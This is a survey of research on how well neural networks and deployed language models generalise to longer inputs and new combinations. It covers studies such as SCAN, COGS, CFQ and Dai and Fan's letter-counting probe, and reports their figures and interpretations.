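For addition modulo 5 with the ordinary chain of thought, the transformers' sharing factor was 0.28, meaning that a single model needed about 3.6 times as many examples as all the separate models put together. For the recurrent networks, the sharing factor was well above 1 with the aligned format and with answers alone. In an extreme case, an LSTM with the aligned format needed two training strings in its best run to learn parity on strings of up to 20 bits, while a transformer with its best format needed about 740.

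The cases with a high sharing factor were also the ones in which networks succeeded at twice the training length. All these models could pass a short test, because a network with enough data can be perfect at every length in the training range whether it has one procedure or a different one for each length. The two kinds of network differ in how much data they needed, but nobody can determine that amount from a finished model. The study required more than 200,000 training runs.

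*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong in a single long answer. The researchers trained eight-layer transformers to find shortest routes on a 2,000-point grid map with some connections blocked. Given a start and an end point, the model had to write the moves (north, south, east or west) without any working. The researchers tested it on three separate maps, for which the training data included random walks but no shortest routes.

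The model succeeded more than 90% of the time on the new maps when routes were no longer than those in training. It did much worse on longer routes, on both the familiar map and the new ones. Unfamiliar sequence positions probably didn't cause this, because the model had first trained on random walks much longer than any of the routes.

A model could get a long route wrong in at least two ways. It could make a mistake on a short stretch that it would also get wrong by itself, which is more likely on a longer route because there are more stretches. Or it could be able to solve every stretch separately but fail to combine them. To tell these apart, the researchers cut each long route into two halves, both within the training range, and gave the model each half as a separate problem.

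| | Routes of 21 to 30 moves | Routes of 31 to 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves correct as separate problems | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, when both halves are | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The halves got only a little harder. The model solved 53% of the longer routes, but it would have solved about 71% if it had joined correct halves as reliably as it did on the shorter routes. So most of the decline came from joining the halves. Testing only routes within the training range would not have shown this, nor would multiplying the success rates of the two halves.

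### When written steps help and when they hurt

A chain of thought greatly extends what a transformer can express, so models that write out their steps might do better on long problems. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) tested this in *Boule or Baguette?* with more than 23 million statements of propositional logic, which combines true-or-false claims with words such as "and", "or" and "implies". Every statement had a proof or disproof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

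One study fine-tuned models from three families (Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3) on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median, and tested them on statements with longer proofs. Some models learned to write the proof and then the verdict (true or false), while others learned to give only the verdict.

Models that wrote proofs generally did better on the two sets with many different statements and relatively short proofs, while models that answered directly did better on the two with less variety and long proofs. The title compares the first kind of set to a boule, a round loaf, and the second to a baguette. The largest gap was about 50 percentage points, for a model with 7 billion parameters on statements about fitting pigeons into too few holes, which can require extremely long proofs.

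To see how this could happen, the researchers built a much simpler task. Symbols form several separate chains, such as A → B → C → D, and the model has to say whether one symbol leads to another. It trains on nearby pairs and is tested on more distant ones. A model that answers directly can learn associations between particular symbols on a chain, but these don't carry over reliably to distant pairs. In the experiments, its accuracy on distant pairs fell roughly with the square of the number of chains, so doubling the number of chains cut accuracy to about a quarter. A model that first listed the chain could look for the other symbol in the list, and its accuracy did not fall as the number of chains grew.

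Longer chains had the opposite effect. A longer chain also makes the list longer, so the one relevant symbol makes up a smaller share of what attention averages over. Doubling the network's width let the direct model learn chains twice as long, but the listing model could learn chains only about 1.4 times as long.

This explains the results on the simple task, in which the networks had a single layer. The researchers do not claim that it explains the large models, whose main difficulty on deep problems seems to have been failing to finish. The logic experiment has two other limits. The models had already trained on large bodies of text, so we can be certain of the training range only for the fine-tuning. They also learned to imitate proofs that the researchers supplied, whereas developers train many reasoning models by rewarding correct answers and letting the models develop their own working.

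### Failing only at the end

A model has to learn when to stop as well as what to write. It stops by producing a special end token. If all the answers in training have at most 50 symbols, the end token never comes later than position 51. The model could then learn to stop when the answer is complete, or it could learn that answers end by position 51, and either habit would fit the training data perfectly.

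When given a string of 70 symbols to copy, a model with the second habit may copy the first 50 correctly and stop. Under exact match scoring it gets zero, the same as a model that writes 70 random symbols. This is the stopping artefact, in which the model fails only because it ends its output in the wrong place. A model that writes the complete answer and then continues also gets zero.

Researchers can check for the artefact by telling the model how long the answer should be, or by blocking the end token until the output reaches that length. Supplying the length corrected the failures of some models in the University of Washington thesis on random RASP-L programs. Without such a check, a score can understate how much of a rule the model has learned, although the user of a copying program still gets an incomplete copy.

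The failures in the logic experiment are related but harder to classify. On statements that needed long proofs, models that wrote proofs often never reached a verdict, which Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan counted as an error. Excluding those cases, these models generally gave fewer wrong verdicts than models that answered directly, so the 50-point gap does not mean that writing a proof made the models worse at judging the statements. But supplying the right length might not fix an unfinished proof as it does an unfinished copy, because the proof may have gone wrong much earlier.

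The simpler task suggests a way to reduce the problem. The model generalised much better when it listed the whole chain every time than when it ended the list at the target symbol. One possible reason is that listing the whole chain made every list the same length, so the model did not have to determine when to stop.

### What extends the range

Copying a string is a good example of a task where a change in a model's design can help it handle longer inputs, because it is clear what the model has to find. Suppose the input is a short heading, the string, a line break and a second heading, after which the model writes its copy. To write the tenth symbol, the model needs to find the tenth symbol of the original. The distance back to that symbol depends on the string's length, which makes the task awkward for RoPE, a position encoding suited to looking back a fixed distance.

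In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the single position number with a row number and a column number. Each line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. In their experiments, the two headings took up the same number of columns, so each symbol in the copy was directly below its original.

| Length of string | Distance back to the original, in tokens | Distance back, in rows and columns |
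|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | one row up, same column |
| 100 | 103 | one row up, same column |
| 10,000 | 10,003 | one row up, same column |

2D-RoPE applies rotary encoding to the row and the column separately. The models trained on copying strings made from two symbols, with lengths from 1 to 100. A one-layer model with 2D-RoPE copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times the training length, and a 12-layer model did so at up to 100 times. Models with standard encodings failed on longer strings.

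The choice of training strings mattered too. A model can usually copy a random string with a shortcut: it looks up the last dozen or so symbols it wrote and writes whatever follows them. This works because a run that long rarely occurs twice in a random string. Models with standard encodings learned to copy random strings perfectly but did badly on strings that contained far more of one symbol than the other, where the same runs recur. Training on these lopsided strings fixed the problem within the training range but did not extend the range of lengths the models could copy.

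The benefit of 2D-RoPE is fairly narrow. When Wen and colleagues replaced the line break with a different separator, 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage, though a version that learns where rows begin still worked. They also used 2D-RoPE in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which kept their advantage in copying after fine-tuning and did about as well as ordinary models on common-sense questions. But the designers worked out the alignment that copying needs and built it in. There is no reason to expect rows and columns to help with parity, where the answer depends on all the symbols together.

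A simpler approach is to add some longer examples to the training data. The route-finding model did relatively poorly on routes of 30 moves, but its success rate on them rose to nearly 90% when Tong, Ye and colleagues added routes of 32 and 34 moves as about 1% of the training data. Adding routes of 22 and 24 moves helped only slightly, even at 12% of the data, and adding routes of 80 moves made performance worse.

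This is useful in practice, but it is not length generalisation, because once the training data contains routes of 34 moves, a route of 30 is inside the training range. The model still needed to see examples at around the length of the test, which is what we would expect if it learns lengths more or less separately. This also makes results from commercial models harder to interpret. A few long examples somewhere in the training data could produce good results at around those lengths, and a tester might mistake these for evidence of a rule that works at any length.

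Other changes to the training did not help the route-finding model beyond its range. Training repeatedly on the same routes at first improved its results on longer ones, then made them much worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each correct shortest route, avoided that decline but never beat the best model trained on examples. Letting the model try ten times and keep the shortest route did not help much either. Accuracy rose at every length but still fell as routes got longer.

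### From small models to large ones

Most of the networks in these experiments are small and are trained on only one task. Commercial models are far larger and are trained on a huge variety of text, from which they might pick up procedures they would never learn from the task alone. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked whether the limits found in small transformers still apply after training on such varied text.

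They used tasks on which theory makes clear predictions. In a retrieval task, the model gets a string and a symbol from it, and has to output the item next to that symbol. In the string B 7 K 7 Q, for example, the item after the first 7 is K, and the item after the last 7 is Q. A C-RASP program that uses positions can find the item after the first 7, but no such program can find the item after the last 7, for much the same reason that none can solve the flip-flop task. Such a program can copy a string if no symbol repeats, but not if symbols can repeat. Finding the item before the 7 is as hard as finding the one after it, and copying backwards is as hard as copying forwards.

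The researchers first gave the tasks to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, with a few examples in the prompt and no further training. The strings had 10 to 50 symbols. The results did not match the theory. The models copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, although that task has no program, and did badly at finding the item next to the first occurrence, even though a program for it exists. They were also consistently better at looking to the right than to the left, probably because ordinary text contains far more examples of continuing a sequence than of reversing it.

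So theory was a poor guide to which short instances these models could solve, but it was a better guide on longer ones. When the models had to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of meaningless pseudo-Latin, they sometimes skipped or inserted text. Almost all of these errors began at tokens that had more than one possible continuation elsewhere in the passage, where theory predicts that copying is difficult. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, so a test using only meaningful text would not have revealed the weakness.

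Neither of these tests has a known training range. Veitsman and colleagues set one by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on inputs of up to 100 tokens, then testing it on inputs of 101 to 200. To avoid testing the model on untrained positions, they shifted all the position numbers in each training example by a random amount. A short input might occupy positions 90 to 130, for example, so the model trained on every position it would need in the test. They counted only training runs in which the model had fully learned the training data.

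Accuracy stayed perfect on the longer inputs for all six tasks with a C-RASP program and dropped for all four without one. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. Pretraining had made some tasks easier to perform on request, but it had not changed which ones the models could still do on inputs longer than those used in fine-tuning.

This is the best evidence here that results from small models carry over to large ones, but it comes from one model, GPT-2, which at 1.5 billion parameters is no longer large and handles positions differently from most current models. A bigger uncertainty is that a commercial model may have been trained on problems as long as most of those people give it. Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether length generalisation would matter much in that case. Small models can therefore help identify which rules are likely to fail on longer problems,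 such as rules that depend on the latest of several values, but we can't use them to predict whether a particular commercial model will fail at a hundred steps or a hundred thousand.

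## Tests on new combinations of known parts

A problem longer than those in training usually has more parts, and it often combines them in ways that a shorter problem can't. Researchers use tests of compositional generalisation to try to isolate the new combinations, if possible without making the problem longer. If a model fails on long problems because of the combinations they contain, a short test with the right combinations could reveal the weakness.

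### Three benchmarks

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, the benchmark of 20,910 commands, such as "jump twice", built from 13 words. The command "jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping, so its correct output is LTURN LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained small recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested the networks on the rest, splitting the commands in several ways. The table gives the average score of the best network design for each split.

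| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of the list | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | up to 22 actions | 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" held out | "turn left" only by itself | longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" held out | "jump" only by itself | longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last two splits, the networks also trained on the other verbs in all kinds of commands. To succeed with "jump", they had to infer that it combines with other words as "walk" does. "Turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left". The networks did much better on "jump" after training on longer commands that contained it, reaching 38.3% with 8 such commands and 88.4% with 32.

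The length split also tests new combinations. One test command is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 16 + 9 = 25 actions. The networks had seen each half joined to other commands, but never these two halves together, because training commands were limited to 22 actions. Some of the failures occurred because the networks ended their output too early. When Lake and Baroni blocked the end token until the output was the right length, the best network's score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, though it still solved only 22.8% of the commands that needed 48 actions.

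*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English, which the model has to translate into a logical notation. For example, "A cat smiled" becomes `cat(x1) AND smile.agent(x2, x1)`, meaning that x1 is a cat and is the one who smiles in event x2. The benchmark has 21 kinds of new combination. Eighteen put a known word in a new role, such as using "hedgehog" as an object when it was only a subject in training. The other three change the sentence structure. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, and the test uses them as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned." The other two nest phrases or clauses 3 to 12 deep, while the training sentences go no deeper than two.

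Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of the kinds they were trained on, but 16–35% on the new combinations. Nearly all their correct answers on the new combinations involved words in new roles, a task that *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) likens to filling in fixed templates. They scored at or near zero on the structural cases.

Deeper nesting also makes the answers longer, and 90.3% of the errors on deeply nested sentences were answers that ended too early. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, point out that the correct answers also need variable names that never occur in training, and they consider the task practically impossible for such networks. Kim and Linzen had found that only 0.5% of the errors had the right structure but the wrong variable numbers,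 so the names were probably not the only obstacle.

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) built CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions that a model must turn into database queries. Many of the questions are about films. For example, "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a person's name, becomes `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`. The researchers calculated which questions to put in training and which in the test, instead of choosing a word or phrase to hold out.

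### Measuring how new the combinations are

Keysers and colleagues call the parts atoms and their combinations compounds. Their own illustration has two questions in each set:

| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| Who directed Inception? | Who produced Inception? |
| Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger? | Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger? |

Both sets contain the same names, verbs and question forms, equally often, but they pair the verbs with different question forms. To measure such differences, let p be an item's share of the training set and q its share of the test set. Then

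divergence = 1 − Σ p^α × q^(1 − α),

where the sum runs over all the items. It is 0 if the two sets have identical shares and 1 if they have no items in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. In the example, the atom divergence is 0. If we count only pairs of a question form and a verb as compounds, the compound divergence is 1, because no pair occurs in both sets.

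Now suppose that a tenth of the training questions use the test pairs:

| Pair | Share of training | Share of test |
|---|---|---|
| who + direct | 45% | 0% |
| did + produce | 45% | 0% |
| who + produce | 5% | 50% |
| did + direct | 5% | 50% |

Each verb still makes up half of the verbs in both sets, and each question form half of the question forms, so the atom divergence is still 0. The compound divergence is 1 − 2 × (0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9), or about 0.21. With α at 0.5, it would be 0.68. Because α is only 0.1, even a few training examples of a combination greatly reduce the divergence, so the measure depends mostly on whether a combination occurs in training at all.

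In the real dataset, the atoms are the rules that generate the questions, and the compounds are groups of rules that apply together. A search program assigns questions to the two sets to maximize compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The resulting maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits have a compound divergence of about 0.7. The three networks that Keysers and colleagues trained scored 97–99% on a random split of CFQ and 15–19% on the MCD splits. On MCD splits of SCAN, they scored 1–6%.

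Tests of length and tests of new combinations partly overlap. SCAN's length split has a compound divergence of 0.44, compared with 0.05 for a random split, and in the MCD splits the training answers are shorter on average than the test answers. Across the CFQ splits, compound divergence explained 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length explained 11–22%. But accuracy on the split by output length was lower than its compound divergence would predict, so length probably added some difficulty too.

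### Scores in 2026

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) tested two pretrained models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). They first trained the models to imitate correct answers, then used reinforcement learning, rewarding only entirely correct answers.

| Split | Llama, imitation only | Llama, with reinforcement learning | Qwen, imitation only | Qwen, with reinforcement learning |
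|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ, MCD1 | 91.0% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| CFQ, MCD2 | 74.9% | 76.4% | 74.0% | 75.7% |
| CFQ, MCD3 | 77.4% | 81.5% | 73.7% | 76.5% |

The CFQ scores are far above the 15–19% of 2019. Scores on the length split have hardly risen since 2017, when a small recurrent network scored 20.8%. Llama reached only 23.4%, even with a reward that gave partial credit. The COGS row is harder to compare with the original results because Fu and Liu list 3,000 test sentences, while the full set of new combinations has 21,000.

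Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce. When Fu and Liu sampled ten answers to each command in the length split and counted the command as solved if any answer was right, Llama scored 23.8% both with and without reinforcement learning. They also found that the models trained only by imitation made more errors that copied common fragments of the training answers.

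Moisio and colleagues changed the training data instead. They suspected that transformers did badly on the structural cases in COGS because the training sentences contain so few kinds of noun phrase. A network trained on many kinds of noun phrase as both subjects and objects should be more likely to treat them as interchangeable. To test this, they added new kinds of phrase to the training sentences one after another and tested the models on sentences like "The cake on the table burned". None of the training sets had a subject with a phrase like "on the table".

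| Training sentences, each row including the additions above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| More sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| Phrases such as "eating a bone", in subjects and objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses such as "that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points in the relative-clause row, but the overall trend is clear. The first row shows that more data of the same kinds did not help. The researchers also made 120 versions of SCAN in which they controlled the variety of words and of structures separately. Accuracy on a new word and on new structures rose similarly, from 0–3% with little variety to 60–90% with a lot. This is good evidence against Kim and Linzen's conclusion that new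 structures are inherently harder for transformers than new words.

The result from Moisio and colleagues also complicates the use of compound divergence. In these versions of SCAN, adding variety to the training set increased both its divergence from the test set and the model's accuracy, whereas Keysers and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as divergence rose. The two results are compatible because the studies raised divergence in different ways. Keysers and colleagues divided one dataset in different ways, so higher divergence meant that training left out more of what the test needed. Moisio and colleagues kept the test the same and added other useful examples to the training set. Divergence alone therefore does not show how much the training data helps.

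Some researchers argue that a test is unfair if the training data never shows a rule applied to the kind of phrase that appears in the test. Moisio and colleagues reply that people understand new sentence structures all the time. The objection is stronger when the training data contains no combinations. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) trained models to infer single operations on a sequence from examples, then tested them on two operations applied in turn. A standard model scored 100% on single operations and 13% on pairs. Learning the single operations was not enough for the model to combine them reliably, but nothing in its training had shown that operations could be combined.

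### Composition or recombination

A high score could mean that a model applies the rules behind the examples, or that it fits new words into patterns it already knows. Lake and Baroni saw signs of such pattern-fitting even in a network that scored about 90% on the "turn left" split. It answered "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. In a typical run, all 45 of its errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) found that overlap between a network's internal features predicted which SCAN combinations it would get wrong, so errors like these may be partly predictable from those features.

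The recent argument is about a network that Lake and Baroni published in 2023. They used many small invented languages to train it to infer a new language from a few examples. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. The network did well on new languages, and they took this as evidence that a standard neural network can combine parts systematically.

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks for compositionality*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of transformer, which scored 95.2% on the benchmark. But 178 of the 200 test languages were new only in their vocabulary, since their rule forms had occurred together in training. Another 21 combined familiar forms into a new set, and only one had a new form.

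They then ran experiments that separate the two explanations better than the benchmark does. In one, they paired the input side of a familiar kind of rule with an output side that had occurred only with other rules. The transformer scored 95% on these new pairings, about the same as on familiar ones. They also changed features that the training rules had shared, such as the position of the function word or the number of phrases it applied to. The examples demonstrated the changed rules just as often, but the transformer's accuracy on several kinds of changed rule was only 13–45%. In some cases it could not reproduce the examples, so those cases are weak evidence of whether it could extend a rule. But accuracy was also low on changed rules whose examples it reproduced well.

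Another experiment used only familiar kinds of rule. The rule f joins two phrases in reverse order, and the rule g joins them in the order given. The examples showed both rules and both ways of combining them, and the transformer reproduced every example. The researchers then gave it queries that applied the rules three times, and also asked it for the inner and outer parts of each query separately.

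| Query | Both parts correct when asked separately | Whole query correct |
|---|---|---|
| f, g, f | 98.8% | 0% |
| g, f, g | 100% | 2.6% |

The transformer solved every query of the form f, f, f, which is just as long, so length can't explain these failures. About 80% of its answers to f, g, f would have been correct for f, f, f. The route-finding model also failed to combine parts it could solve, but its routes were longer than any in training, while these queries were no longer than those in training. A program that asked the transformer for the two parts in turn would have solved nearly all of these queries.

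Lake and Baroni had said they expected their network to succeed only on languages like those in its training. That explains the failures on changed rules, but it explains less well the failures on three-part queries, which used familiar rules at familiar lengths. They had also compared their network with people, and nobody knows how people would do on these queries. Even so, recombination seems the better description of what this network learned. That ability is still useful, since the network scored 95% on new pairings.

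The improvement that Moisio and colleagues found could also be recombination, but of whole phrases instead of single words. Using the original COGS notation, accuracy on the new subjects was 0.2% when they added phrases such as "eating a bone" only to subjects, and 32.0% when they added them to both subjects and objects. The second training set includes examples of the same kind of phrase in both positions, which a network would need in order to substitute one for another. Distinguishing substitution from a more general rule would require a test like the three-part queries, in which every substitution is familiar but the whole is not.

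### What a pretrained model may already have seen

As with instance length, researchers can control which combinations a pretrained model sees during fine-tuning, but not during pretraining. A subject like "the cake on the table" is new to a network trained only on COGS, but such subjects are common in ordinary English. Moisio and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jabbar and colleagues in which pretrained models had no trouble with them. The benchmarks have also been public for years, so a pretrained model may have been trained on some of the test questions and their answers.

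One remedy is to use words that the model is unlikely to know. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) found that pretrained models did much worse on a version of the benchmark with words they had not seen in pretraining, while models without pretraining did about as well as on the original. Some of the pretrained models' apparent skill at combining words therefore came from already knowing the words. But the sentence structures stay the same when the words change, so this check can't rule out that a model has seen those structures thousands of times.

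Pretraining helps partly for reasons other than prior exposure. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on non-English text, or only on computer code, also improved scores on SCAN and COGS, which are both in English. These models could hardly have seen the held-out English combinations, so they must have learned something more general that helped.

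A high score on these benchmarks shows that a large model can handle the combinations tested, but if its training data is unknown, the score doesn't show whether those combinations were new to the model. Low scores are easier to interpret, because prior exposure would normally raise them. Llama and Qwen may well have seen SCAN before, and they still failed on more than three-quarters of its longer commands.

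## Counting, copying and state tracking in deployed models

A tester who doesn't know a deployed model's training range can still take one simple task and keep lengthening it until the model fails. The best tasks are ones a person with a pencil could do at any length, such as counting letters or copying a string, because missing knowledge can't explain a failure.

A test like this measures how far a good score on short problems extends, but it is less informative about why the model fails beyond that point. Suppose a model can add numbers of up to 40 digits and fails on longer ones. If its training sums also stopped at 40 digits, it has failed to generalise to greater lengths. If they stopped at 10 digits, it has generalised to four times the training length. If they went up to 200 digits, it has failed on problems like those it trained on, which is not a failure of length generalisation.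 This also makes it hard to compare models, because the one with the higher limit may just have trained on longer examples.

### Counting identical items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models how many times the letter a occurs in a sequence such as `a, a, a, a`. They began with one item and added one at a time, asking once at each length, and accepted only the exact number. The models had no tools, so they could not write a program to count. The researchers tested both settings when users could switch a model's reasoning on or off, for a total of 296 measurements.

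The length at which a model first makes a mistake is a poor measure of its limit, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model answered correctly at some greater length. Dai and Fan instead look for the model's "counting capacity", the length at which it goes from mostly right to mostly wrong.

Suppose a model is right at every length from 1 to 60 except 23, and wrong at every length from 61 to 80 except 70. For each possible cut k, the method works out the accuracy on either side and then how probable the whole record would be with those two accuracies. The logarithm of that probability is

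ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂),

where n is the number of lengths tested, c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of correct answers up to the cut and beyond it, and p₁ and p₂ are the matching accuracies. The method accepts a cut only if p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. A cut after 22 breaks this condition, because the model is still right at 38 of the 58 longer lengths. The best cut is after 60, where p₁ is 59/60, p₂ is 1/20 and ℓ is about −9.1. A single accuracy for the whole record gives about −45.0. Two accuracies must beat one by more than ln n, which is 4.4 here, and they do so easily, so the counting capacity is 60.

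Some measurements ended because the model used up its token allowance before answering. The other 256 ended in wrong answers, and their median counting capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on, although the test could go up to 3,000.

| Year of release | Measurements | Median counting capacity | Median context window, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
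| 2023 | 4 | 35 | 12,288 |
| 2024 | 22 | 27 | 128,000 |
| 2025 | 106 | 44 | 230,400 |
| 2026 | 124 | 56 | 1,000,000 |

The last two columns show that context windows grew about 80-fold while counting capacity less than doubled. The 2023 row covers only four models, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. Newer versions of a model are sometimes worse at counting. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 counted to 622, Opus 4.7 to 156 and Opus 5 to 132.

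Accuracy usually falls sharply within a narrow range of lengths. When Dai and Fan scanned OpenAI's GPT-5.4 five times around its limit, it was right at least 80% of the time up to 205 items and at most 20% of the time by 216. A tester who stopped at 200 items would have had little warning of this drop. In the models they rescanned, accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over a range equal to about a tenth of the model's counting capacity, though for GPT-5.6 Sol the range was 43% of capacity.

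Repeated scans around the limit mostly agreed to within a few per cent. A single scan that started from short sequences could differ from the others by 20–30%, so smaller differences between two models are weak evidence that the models really differ.

A model's counting capacity and its wrong answers near that limit are consistent enough to identify it. Dai and Fan tested eight Claude model names on a site that resells access to models. All eight had a counting capacity of 460 to 480 and gave nearly identical answers, although the genuine models' capacities range from 92 to 622. The reseller later confirmed that one model was answering under all the Claude names. Anyone who tests a model through a third party may also be testing a different one.

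### What the wrong answers look like

Many of the errors that Dai and Fan recorded on long sequences do not scatter around the true number, as they would if a model sometimes skipped an item or counted one twice. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, for instance, gave 197 for a sequence of 297 items, and 32 of its 47 wrong answers beyond its limit were exactly 100 too low.

Among 56 answers beyond the limit, the model got the whole number right only 9 times but the last digit right 49 times. When asked for the last digit alone, it was right in 233 of 240 tests, at lengths of up to 479. So the model was still tracking the units after it had dropped a hundred from its count. It made the same error when it wrote the number in words or with spaces between the digits, so the mistake occurs before the final answer, possibly in the reasoning text.

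Other wrong answers were particular round numbers, whatever the true count, and were probably guesses. Once models had lost count, they were also more likely to ignore the instruction to reply with a single number, and some copied the sequence back or added conversation.

### A different comma

A procedure for counting should give the same answer whatever separates the items. Dai and Fan tested this by repeating the scan with eleven combinations of counted symbol and separator. The table gives the counting capacity of five models for the letter "a" with each of four separators.

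| Model | Comma | Space | Vertical bar | Section sign (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 217 | 295 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 125 | 170 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 89 | 42 | 76 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55 | 50 | 55 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 12 | 11 | 12 | 10 |

Changing the comma to a section sign cut Claude Sonnet 5's capacity from 89 to 19 but hardly affected Gemini 3.7 Flash's. The counted symbol can matter as much. Llama 4 Maverick counted to 55 with `a` but only to 5 with `aa`. The number of tokens per item explains very little of these differences.

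The ranking of models is more stable across encodings than their measured capacities are. Across 16 models and all eleven encodings, the choice of model accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and the encoding for 6%, with the rest due to noise and particular pairings of model and encoding. But those 16 models differ enormously in capacity. Among six open-weight models with fairly similar capacities, the model accounted for 39% and the encoding for 30%. We can therefore say with some confidence that Gemini 3.7 Flash counts further than DeepSeek-V3.2, but it makes less sense to say that a model "can count to 89" without saying what it was counting.

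### When written reasoning helps

Dai and Fan compared the counting capacity of 77 models with reasoning on and off, after checking from the token counts that the switch had worked. The median change from turning reasoning on was zero, even though a chain of thought gives a model somewhere to keep a tally and the typical model used 224 times as many tokens. Half of the changes were between a loss of 3 items and a gain of 7.

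Some gains were much larger than the median. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 12 items to at least 70. Its true capacity could be higher, because it was one of 16 models that ran out of tokens with reasoning on before they clearly lost count. Giving those 16 models four times the allowance moved the median change across all 77 pairs to just one item. Ten of the 16 still had no clear limit, so the effect of reasoning on those ten is uncertain.

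Dai and Fan's explanation is that a tally is useful only if it can be matched to a place in the sequence. A person counting pencil marks can cross off each one, but a model that writes "57" can't tell where to resume, because nothing in the text distinguishes the 57th `a` from the 58th. The written reasoning fits this explanation. In 247 of the 697 wrong attempts that the researchers read, the model counted items in a list it had written itself instead of the ones in the question. One such list reached 1,000 before the model wrote that it still had to count the actual string.

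In 434 of the 697, the final answer did not follow from the visible working. Some correct answers didn't follow from it either. For example, one model stopped its written tally at 93 and then correctly answered 198. The visible working is weaker evidence about what the models were doing, because reasoning text is not always a faithful record and some companies show only a summary of it.

If the explanation is right, reasoning should help much more when each step has its own label. Dai and Fan tried three tasks of this kind, with up to 320 steps. In one, the model follows a shuffled chain of links from word to word. In another, it applies a list of additions and subtractions to a starting number. In the third, it runs a four-state machine, using a table that gives the next state for each input word.

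| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Counting identical items | 89 | 115 |
| Following links | 299 | at least 320 |
| Running total | at least 320 | at least 320 |
| Four-state machine | at least 320 | at least 320 |

Both models went much further on these tasks than they could count, but still made errors. Claude Sonnet 5 ran the four-state machine correctly in only 88% of tests. Gemini 3.7 Flash is a partial exception because it counts to 352 but reached its limit on the running total after 276 updates.

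The researchers also asked 13 models, with reasoning on and off, to track four objects through a series of swaps, a level 4 problem in the StateBench hierarchy. Reasoning increased the number of swaps a model could usually follow in 12 of the 13, by a median factor of 4.6, compared with 1.07 for counting. Each swap names the objects involved, so a model can reread the text and work through the swaps again.

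The benefit can be even larger. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* gives models a list of equalities between variables and asks whether two of the variables are equal. The researchers varied how likely the list was to directly link any given pair. The table shows each model's error rate at the hardest setting, with 144 variables.

| Model | Reasoning | Highest error rate |
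|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | off | over 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | off | about 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | on | about 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | on | about 1% |
| GPT-5 mini | on | about 1% |

An error rate above 90% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing. The rate peaked when each pair of variables had about a 3.5% chance of a direct link, or roughly 360 links in all. The researchers attribute the peak to the complexity of the network at that point. A simpler explanation is that nearly all the variables are connected at that density, so the right answer is almost always yes, but few pairs are linked directly. A model that answers yes only when it finds a direct link would be wrong nearly every time, but would do very well on a test made up only of directly linked pairs and unconnected pairs.

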